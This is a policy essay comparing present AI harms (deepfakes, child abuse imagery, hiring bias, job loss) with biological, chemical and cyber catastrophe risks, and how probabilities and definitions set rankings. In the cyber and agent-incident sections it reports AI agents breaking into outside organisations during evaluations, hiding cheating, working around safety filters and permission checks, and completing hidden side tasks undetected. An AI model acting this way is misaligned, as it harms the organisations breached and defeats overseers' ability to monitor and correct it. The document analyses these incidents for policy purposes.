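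For adults, a survey comes closer to measuring a rate than any count of incidents does. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), and 2.2% said they had been victims. People who don't know a fake of them exists could not report it, and some respondents may have misjudged whether an image was synthetic. The survey also predates the most public episode of this kind.

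In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and counted swimwear as well as nudity, so its total is not a count of crimes. In January 2026, X limited the feature to paying users, then announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

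The episode suggests that mainstream products, and not only old or obscure software, produce deepfakes. A leading AI developer had put the tool inside a large social network, where the results were public and users copied one another's requests. The company could also change the tool's behaviour within days. The frontier laboratories that safety institutes deal with are therefore among the right organisations to regulate for this harm.

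The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed. Its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reports that the number of realistic AI videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. The videos often included real, recognisable victims, and 65% fell into the most severe legal category.

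The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that IWF analysts confirmed 6,310 AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse in the first six months of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025. Most showed girls, and most showed children aged seven to 13.

The comparison is less dramatic than it looks because 2025 seems to have been a low year for still images. A 14% rise to 8,029 implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them images. If the IWF counted consistently, still images fell by more than a third in 2025 while videos rose sharply. Even so, if the early pace continued, the 2026 total would be far above the 2024 total. A single discovery can also add many items but few victims, because, as the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes, some creators generate large sets of images of the same child.

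AI material is still a small part of what the IWF handles, though its share is much larger for videos than for reports. The IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) lists 491 reports containing realistic AI material in 2025, up from 193. Those 491 equal about 0.16% of the 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds in the IWF's *Annual Report 2025*. The 3,440 AI videos equal about 5% of the 63,682 videos that the IWF confirmed as criminal that year.

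Children also report fakes of themselves through Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline that lets under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. It received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these may involve ordinary image editing. By the end of June, analysts had confirmed and acted on 268 reports that involved suspected fakes, according to ESCB, a British child-safeguarding body.

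It is easier to judge how much of this harm depends on AI than how much fraud does, because hardly anyone could have made thousands of realistic videos by hand, as the 2024 figure of 13 illustrates. It is much harder to know whether synthetic material leads to more physical abuse of children. A child whose face appears in it is harmed either way, which helps explain why governments that disagree about most AI law have been willing to ban sexual deepfakes.

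### Discrimination

Software can discriminate without any rule that mentions race or sex. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a tool that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The tool used each patient's predicted medical costs as a measure of need. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the tool rated Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that correcting the error would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

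Training data can cause a different kind of failure. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial face-classification software had error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Photo collections used to build and test such software contained far more light-skinned faces.

Much of the classic evidence concerns narrow systems like these two. It strongly supports the premise that AI discriminates, but provides little information about frontier models.

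Language models have since come into use in one of the same areas, screening job applicants. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues had five widely used models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They randomly assigned each résumé a name that signalled race and sex, so differences in average scores could not come from differences in qualifications. The models gave women higher scores than comparable men, and Black men lower scores than comparable white men. The researchers estimated that if an employer accepted everyone above a fixed score, these biases would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

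*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024), tested a different kind of model and got a different result. Its three embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. Names associated with white people came out ahead in 85% of tests, and names associated with women in only 11%. Those percentages show how often a group came out ahead, not by how much, so they can't be compared directly with the one to three points in the other study. Black men fared badly in both studies, but the results for women conflicted. An employer therefore can't infer the bias of its own software from a published audit of another product.

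Neither audit shows how much discrimination AI adds, because the recruiter a model would replace is often biased too. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to some of the largest American companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The study measured replies rather than job offers, and the companies may have used people, software or both to screen applications. Still, the effect is about the same size as the bias An and colleagues found in language models, so replacing a recruiter with a model would not obviously make the average applicant from a disfavoured group worse off.

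Screening software changes how that bias is distributed. Recruiters have different prejudices, so a candidate rejected by one can try another. If a hundred employers buy the same software, it may reject the same candidate at all of them for the same reason. This harm could grow even if each model became somewhat fairer than the people it replaced.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley sued a supplier of hiring software rather than the employers that used it. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the central claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it part of the work of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she gave preliminary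 approval for a nationwide collective action on age discrimination, open to applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its products discriminate.

The two rulings settled who could be sued and whether applicants with similar complaints could proceed together, but not whether the software was biased. Workday told the court that employers had used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue, so any bias could have affected a very large number of them. That figure covers all rejections, fair or unfair. Working out how many were unfair requires seeing how the software scored candidates of different ages with similar qualifications, and rejected applicants seldom have that information. A lawsuit is one of the few ways to obtain it, especially while the EU delays its rules on hiring software.

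### Labour

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that AI safety research concentrates on misuse and existential risk and neglects the disruption of people's livelihoods, which they suggest may be the greatest immediate risk. They cite Demirci and colleagues (2024), who studied online labour markets and found that advertisements for writing and coding work fell by 21% relative to those for more manual work after ChatGPT appeared. Advertisements for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

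Freelance markets are a good place to detect an early effect but a poor guide to the whole economy, because a client can stop buying logos without dismissing anyone. The number of advertisements is also an imprecise measure of the amount of work available, since clients may combine several small tasks into one advertisement, or do some of the work themselves with a chatbot and hire a freelancer for the rest.

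Payroll records cover more ordinary employment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. An occupation is "exposed" if AI could do or help with many of its tasks, as in software development or customer service. The study updates their *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which used data from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found a relative decline of 13%. The new version's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, an important qualification to the 19% figure.

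The 19% is a gap between groups and does not mean that AI eliminated 19% of young people's jobs. If employment in exposed occupations fell by 11% while employment elsewhere rose by 10%, the gap would be about 19%. The young workers in the first group might also have found other work. We can't infer the cause from the gap alone, because exposed occupations differ from the rest in many ways besides their exposure to AI.

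One of those differences is that people can do many exposed jobs from home. Lambert and Schindler propose that remote work, not AI, explains the gap. This is plausible on its face, because new graduates learn a trade largely by sitting near people who know it. A company whose experienced staff work from home may therefore prefer to hire someone who needs no teaching. That would reduce junior hiring in programming but not in nursing, just as displacement by AI would. Only the AI explanation predicts that young workers are also losing ground in exposed jobs that people must do on site.

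In a separate analysis, Wu reports no detectable effect of AI on employment. This null result is informative if the data could have revealed an effect of realistic size. Otherwise, it is consistent with either modest job losses or none. These researchers could also all be partly right, because a decline confined to the youngest workers in a few occupations would barely show in figures for the whole workforce.

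The pattern is similar in South Korea. Bank of Korea research cited in the World Internet Conference report found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of that fall, or 94%. In the same industries, employment among people in their fifties rose. This fits the theory that AI replaces the routine work of beginners and leaves experienced people in demand.

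However, the bank's economists could not isolate AI's causal effect, and noted that changes in companies' hiring practices also played a part. South Korea's young population has also been shrinking, which lowers the number of young people in work even if their employment rate stays the same. Population decline alone would not explain why the losses are concentrated in exposed industries, but a shift by employers from annual graduate recruitment to hiring experienced workers might, if it went furthest in those industries.

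AI's role in causing harm is much clearer for the people who prepare its training data, because their jobs exist only to build it. In 2023 Billy Perrigo of *Time* magazine reported on workers in Kenya who had labelled text for OpenAI through a contractor, Sama. They read descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could train a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. Some described lasting psychological harm. Perrigo calculated their take-home pay at between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while Sama said workers could earn up to $3.74. Under its contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work.

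This is strong evidence, but only about the roughly three dozen people who worked on the project. It does not show how many data workers elsewhere have similar pay or see similar material. The case also complicates the division between present harms and safety work, because the filter was a safety measure that depended on exposing labellers to the kind of text it was meant to keep from ChatGPT's users.

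## Whether biological, chemical and cyber catastrophes are still speculative

The second premise of the distraction argument is that the catastrophes on official lists are speculative. Whether that is true depends on what has to happen before a danger stops being speculative. A model that writes correct laboratory instructions in a test has shown a capability. An attack using those instructions would be an incident, and it would be a catastrophe only if a great many people died or an essential system collapsed. Biological, chemical and cyber risks have reached different stages, so the premise may hold for one and fail for another.

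### Biological weapons

Much of the concern about biology comes from written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about how to rescue experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading virologists averaged 22% on portions of the test, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. According to the same article, Britain's AI Security Institute found in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments.

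These results concern knowledge, but to make a virus, a person must also keep cells alive, measure tiny volumes accurately and notice when something has gone wrong. The first large trial of these skills tested whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do, according to a post for METR (2026) by a researcher who worked on it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a working laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Neither group was given protocols or taught the techniques, and both had to pick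 the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence of tasks was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

Four people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference easily explained by chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

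Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered novices' success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. They also broke the four main tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of them.

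The trial is the best evidence critics have against the claim that novices using AI pose a biological threat. Models that outscored virologists on written tests gave beginners little measurable help in the lab. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and the AI users' confidence in their chatbots fell between the second week and the eighth. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

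How long the finding will last depends on why the models helped so little. If the obstacle was manual skill, a better chatbot might not remove it. But SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. Developers can correct that kind of error in later models.

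The trial was also too small for the actual success rates. Its organisers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one.

The trial also used older models. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. Other limits of the design could make the trial overstate the risk, since participants did not have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, helped to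 pay for the trial, so in this case at least, AI companies funded research that made their products look less dangerous than their warnings had suggested.

Novices did far better with AI on tasks they could do at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared people with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. The study was small, with ten people from outside science and 47 with a technical background. It used models from roughly the same period as the laboratory trial, so the age of the models can't explain why the two results differ. The most likely explanation is that the laboratory trial required people to carry out their plans.

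How much AI would help someone build a complete weapon depends on how many of the steps it improves. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that someone with a 50% chance at each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing them all. If AI improved every step by the 1.4 times that Hong and colleagues estimated, the overall chance would rise to about 8%. If it improved only one step, the overall chance would be about 1.1%. Olvera thinks that AI helps substantially with planning and obtaining what is needed, and that the rest is physical work. The trial shows little sign that improvements multiply from step to step, since the estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32 times, though the interval around that figure is also wide.

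### What developers reported in 2026

No comparable laboratory trial has tested the models of 2026, and the most detailed evidence on them comes from their developers. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

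In June 2026 Anthropic applied these thresholds to Claude Mythos 5. The company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, though it said this was hard to be sure of. It judged that the model fell short of the higher one, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It expected the model to speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

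That doubt came partly from an exercise in which biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three teams included experts on plant disease and three had general microbiologists. Two of the microbiologist teams beat all three plant disease teams. The teams took 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

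Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Mythos 5.1, describes a similar exercise with five teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell whose work was whose. With so few teams, one unusually good pair could reverse the order. Both exercises suggest that AI can make up for much of a trained biologist's lack of specialist knowledge, at least on paper. They are weak evidence about the beginners in Hong's trial, who lacked the training to recognise a bad answer.

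Anthropic's tests of actual weapons scenarios were less alarming. In June, five teams tried to use Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack. They reported moderate to high help from the model with most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Testers of both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 complained of overoptimistic plans, and testers of Mythos 5.1 found errors that took considerable expertise to catch. Anthropic kept the same two judgements for Mythos 5.1.

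The company takes precautions because it cannot rule out that the model could help build a weapon, so "treated as having reached the threshold" does not mean that the ability has been proved. A critic could fairly answer that the company ran most of the tests itself and that the tests with human participants involved only a handful of people. Because of these weaknesses, the findings could overstate or understate the ability. The weaknesses also strengthen the case for outside testing, which the industry-interest charge already supports.

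The trial's results do seem to help forecasters agree. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. The forecasters also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. A fivefold effect is well above the upper end of Hong's interval, but repeating the trial with current models would directly test whether the danger had grown.

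Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted in February 2026 that there had been no AI-enabled biological attack. In October 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a weapons project on its own, obtained biological materials or released a pathogen.

Biological attacks were extremely rare before chatbots, because few people want to carry one out and hardly any of those have the skill. The few years since then without an attack are therefore what we would expect whether or not AI had raised the risk. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer, worries that many malicious people lack only the ability. If he is right, a modest improvement in skill could greatly increase the risk. An article in Persuasion objects that deadly engineered viruses are a risk "hardly unique to AI",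 which is true but doesn't show how much AI adds to that risk.

The critics are right that AI-enabled biological catastrophes and incidents are still speculative, but their premise is out of date if it means that nobody has demonstrated a relevant capability.

### Chemical weapons

There is less public evidence on chemical weapons. Nothing is comparable to Hong's trial, partly because the law and international treaties restrict what researchers can test. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers often study harmless substitutes instead, such as how much a model helps someone synthesise a medicine. In the best-known demonstration, researchers used a narrow tool rather than a general-purpose model. The tool was for making molecules less toxic, and with trivial changes they had it make them more toxic.

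Anthropic's June tests included ten chemists with doctorates, seven of whom used Mythos 5 while three had only the internet. The company reports that the model significantly helped the seven who used it. Their attack plans were plausible on paper, but the model could not solve the problems of scale or confirm that the physics would work. It also made arithmetic errors and presented invented quantities as confidently as ones it had looked up.

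Scale matters particularly here because a chemical agent does not reproduce. A small release of a contagious pathogen could start an epidemic, but an attacker who wanted to kill thousands of people with a chemical would have to make and deliver enough of it to do so. A model that helps a chemist plan a small attack has therefore not brought a catastrophic one equally close.

In September, three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1. Two thought it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a score of zero, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. An average of those scores would mean very little. On this evidence, it is hard to justify grouping chemical and biological weapons under one heading, as official lists usually do. The premise that the danger is speculative is strongest for chemical catastrophe.

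### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks have no laboratory stage at which an attacker can fail, so skill in a test can carry over to real attacks more directly than it does for biological or chemical weapons, though it doesn't always. Bengio and colleagues note that models that find flaws when they can read a program's source code may do worse when they can't, and real attackers often can't. Most tests also cover isolated skills rather than a whole attack.

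The 2025 results on AI cyber abilities were uneven. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Another placed in the top 3% of a contest for high school students but failed every problem in a professional one. Models have improved since, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 has the strongest cyber abilities of any model it has released.

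Criminals and governments have already used AI in cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues describe AI-written ransomware and underground markets that sell ready-made AI hacking tools. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that relied on its models. The company estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. That estimate rests on the company's own analysis, but even a much lower figure would mean that AI had done a large part of a real attack.

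In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. They attributed this partly to models losing track of long tasks and failing to recover from simple errors. Events in July 2026 made that explanation look dated.

During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. Its investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring software worked. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Neither company had meant its tests to reach outside systems.

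Cyber risk has therefore become a present harm, so people who want governments to put existing harms first have a reason to keep it near the top of the list. Richards and colleagues already listed cybersecurity among their present concerns in 2023. A stolen database or a week of emergency repairs harms an organisation whether a person or an AI system broke in.

However, none of these events was a catastrophe, since none caused mass deaths or brought down a power grid, a hospital network or a payment system. To go from breaching one company to causing that kind of damage, attackers would need access to better-protected systems. Software owners can also use the same AI models to find flaws and repair them before attackers exploit them.

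It is also unclear how much AI has added to the total. Bengio and colleagues found that AI had made some attacks faster and let attackers carry out more of them, but they could not say whether it had made attacks more frequent or severe overall. Better detection could account for part of the recorded rise, and the fraud figures have the same weakness.

### What the agent incidents show

People who agree on what happened in July disagree about what it means. One side sees it as a warning about control, because the agents at OpenAI violated their instructions, communicated covertly and hid their cheating. In a reasoning log quoted by Social Europe, an agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but argued for continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence,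 told the broadcaster TVW that companies are trying to build machines far smarter than people without knowing how to do it safely.

In September, after the disclosures, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty. It also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without being detected. The company regards this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

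On the other side, an essay in Breakthrough Journal attributes the behavior of the agents at OpenAI to careless engineering. It argues that the agents had learned to cheat because training rewarded undetected cheating. Their developers then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, put them in a poorly secured test environment and deliberately switched off safeguards the company uses in its commercial products. The essay compares such tests to test flights, which push an aircraft to its limits so that engineers can find its faults. It also argues that talk of extinction has taken time and attention from the more obvious risk of people misusing these tools.

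The Social Europe article similarly blames companies for training models to maximise crude measures, such as the share of tasks they complete. It compares the result to a car with an impressive engine but faulty steering and brakes. It says there is no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better. Anthropic's explanation of its breaches fits this account. The company attributed them to "recklessness", meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

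The two readings are closer than their supporters suggest. Training that rewards cheating explains how an agent came to break its instructions, and catastrophic-risk researchers have worried about this since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. One can think the agents were out of control for a time without believing they had wills of their own. Whether the episode counts as loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it identified them, so the episode would not meet the strict standard of the *International AI Safety Report*, though it could meet the looser one, which also covers evading oversight.

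The claim that everything happened in tests is only partly reassuring, because the organisations the agents entered were real. Anthropic's monitoring also caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and broken permission checks while the company's own staff were using it, in situations nobody had designed to provoke it. These cases were less than 0.01% of the model's monitored outputs, and in all of them the model was trying to finish a task a user had given it.

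If poor practice caused the breaches, ordinary accountability should help. A law could require companies to isolate test systems, report breaches and compensate victims, without having to establish what the agents intended. AI ethics researchers have asked for much the same from companies whose software rejects job applicants. But accountability after the event depends on somebody noticing the breach. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's breaches dated back to April, about three months before it made them public. A delay that long may be tolerable after a minor breach, but it would be much more dangerous if the agents had entered the systems of a hospital or a power company.

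Changes in behavior as models improve should help to decide between the readings. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with the company's cyber safeguards off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an unrequested attack through the software supply chain on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model might be more inclined to exceed its instructions, or both models might try equally often and the newer one might be better at finishing. The number of completed attacks isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

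## How the definition of catastrophe decides the ranking

Officials need a rule for comparing frequent harms with rare ones if they are to rank fraud, which costs people money every year, alongside a pandemic started with AI, which has not yet happened. Catastrophic-risk researchers usually answer the distraction argument by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity, then giving extra weight to irreversible harms and to harms that few people are working to prevent. A danger can therefore rank first without ever having happened. But the ranking depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe, because a wider or narrower definition changes both the probability and the severity.

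Writers on both sides use "catastrophe" loosely. Swoboda and colleagues found that Yoshua Bengio, in an article on catastrophic risk, appears to treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. They also found that Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly separating them. Someone who is thinking of extinction will estimate a small probability and an immense loss, while someone who is thinking of a week without card payments will estimate a higher probability and a much smaller loss. They may seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is when they are only estimating different events.

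### Expected loss

Kasirzadeh (2024) points out in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that people use "risk" to mean an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by the resulting loss. The last of these is expected loss, p × L, where p is the probability that the event happens in a given year and L is the loss it would cause. Kasirzadeh's example is a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations. If the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected loss is $5,000 per consultation.

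An insurer could check that figure against its accounts by averaging over many consultations. A catastrophe that happens once or never has no such average, so its expected loss is a way of setting priorities and doesn't predict what anyone will pay.

In an example with invented figures, AI-enabled fraud is certain to cost the world $20 billion a year, and one possible AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The two expected losses are equal when the annual probability of the catastrophe is 0.2%. At 0.001%, the catastrophe's expected loss is $100 million, and fraud ranks first, with a loss 200 times as large. At 1%, the catastrophe's expected loss is $100 billion, five times the loss from fraud.

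Experts disagree enough about the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI to reverse the ranking. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of one by 2100 at 0.1%, while a group of concerned experts put it at 25%. Spread evenly over the years, those estimates come to roughly 0.001% and 0.4% a year. The ranking changes at 0.2% a year, which lies between them.

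The comparison is rough because the two groups were estimating extinction, which is less likely than a $10 trillion loss and far worse. If each of eight billion lives were valued at $1 million, extinction would cost $8,000 trillion and would outrank the fraud at an annual probability of one in 400,000. Even the sceptics' estimate is higher than that. So the same expert opinions about AI would put fraud first or second, depending on which catastrophe is on the list.

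Probabilities also go out of date. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that officials and researchers with limited resources should spend most of their time on more urgent harms, because machines capable of threatening humanity are still remote. In the example's terms, it claims that p is close to zero for now, and it supports this partly by saying there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician.

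Fourteen months later, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI measured this itself, and such a system is not a superintelligence. Still, a government that had based its ranking on the Brookings argument would have had to reconsider the ranking within two budget cycles.

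### Irreversibility, neglect and what a budget can prevent

By expected loss alone, 500 years of fraud at $20 billion a year are as bad as one $10 trillion catastrophe. Many people would still prefer the fraud. Governments can compensate its victims and learn from last year's cases, but they can't learn from an event that destroys the institutions they would need to recover. This is the reason to give irreversible harms extra weight. The definition of existential risk that Kasirzadeh takes from the philosopher Toby Ord includes irreversibility, since it covers extinction and any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

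The extra weight counts the same loss twice if L already includes everything people would lose because recovery failed. Many events on official lists also wouldn't qualify for the extra weight. The world could probably recover from a $10 trillion loss, for example, which is less than a tenth of what the world economy produces in a year.

Some present harms are permanent for the victims. A 75-year-old who loses her savings to a voice-cloning scam is unlikely to earn them back, and a patient who dies after software denies him care cannot be compensated. Officials who give weight to irreversibility therefore have to decide whether they mean losses that are permanent for a society or for a person.

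How neglected a problem is affects how much the next dollar spent on it will achieve. If a hundred teams are already looking for a danger, one more will probably find less than the first did. This makes neglect a poor guide to how serious a harm is. Neglect also changes as governments act. A country that has built an institute to test frontier models but employs nobody to audit hiring software might find that discrimination is now the neglected problem.

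Spending should depend on how much harm a given budget would prevent, and the larger risk is not always the better use of the money. If the catastrophe in the invented example has an annual probability of 1%, its expected loss is five times the cost of fraud. Suppose a ministry has $100 million to spend. Spending it on fraud would reduce losses by 2%, saving $400 million a year. Spending it on the catastrophe would reduce the annual probability from 1% to 0.999%, saving an expected $100 million. Fraud prevention would then be four times as effective, although fraud is the smaller risk.

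If the same money reduced the probability to 0.99%, the expected saving would be $1 billion and catastrophe prevention would be the better use of the money. The ministry could check whether its fraud programme had worked by counting next year's frauds, but it could not tell by counting whether the probability of a catastrophe had fallen to 0.999% or to 0.99%. Even after showing that a catastrophic risk is large, researchers still have to show that someone knows how to reduce it.

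### Whether the probabilities have a sound basis

All these calculations need a value for p. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, July 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody has a defensible value for extinction by AI. They start from the principle that a state limiting what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and they argue that a forecaster's number is not a reason. They think a forecaster can justify a probability only from past cases, theory or personal judgement.

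Car insurers can estimate risk from the records of thousands of similar drivers, but extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from past deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low estimate, but it would apply only to current technology.

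Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often a large one should happen. Physicists can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and end most farming. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable model for AI, where the unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it.

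The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

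A forecaster's record on other questions can't settle who is right either, as Narayanan and Kapoor show. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always knows the true probability, and a second gives the same figures except that she never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the first would score better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

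It can also be unclear what a forecaster is estimating. A reader commenting on the essay observes that we can calculate the danger from an asteroid by assuming nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such starting point, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a product. Two forecasters could therefore give different probabilities only because one assumed better safeguards.

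This criticism is very strong against precise figures for extinction, but weaker against the cyberattacks and biological attacks that most official lists emphasise. Lohn notes that computer intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics and trace chains of cause and effect. No such record exists for AI-assisted pandemics, but the laboratory trials of novices measure one part of the probability, and larger trials could measure it better.

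A government that refuses to give a probability must still decide how much to spend on a danger. If it spends nothing, it acts as if the danger were too unlikely or too hard to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and they want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and would be useful even if the risk were negligible. Better security for hospital networks would qualify, since it also stops ordinary criminals. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk.

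Another reader asks in a comment how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable, and whether policies should also be useful if the risk turns out to be high. They partly answer in a footnote, placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a good principle for judging a ban on training new models, but it is a much weaker objection to a duty to report accidents, which limits hardly anyone.

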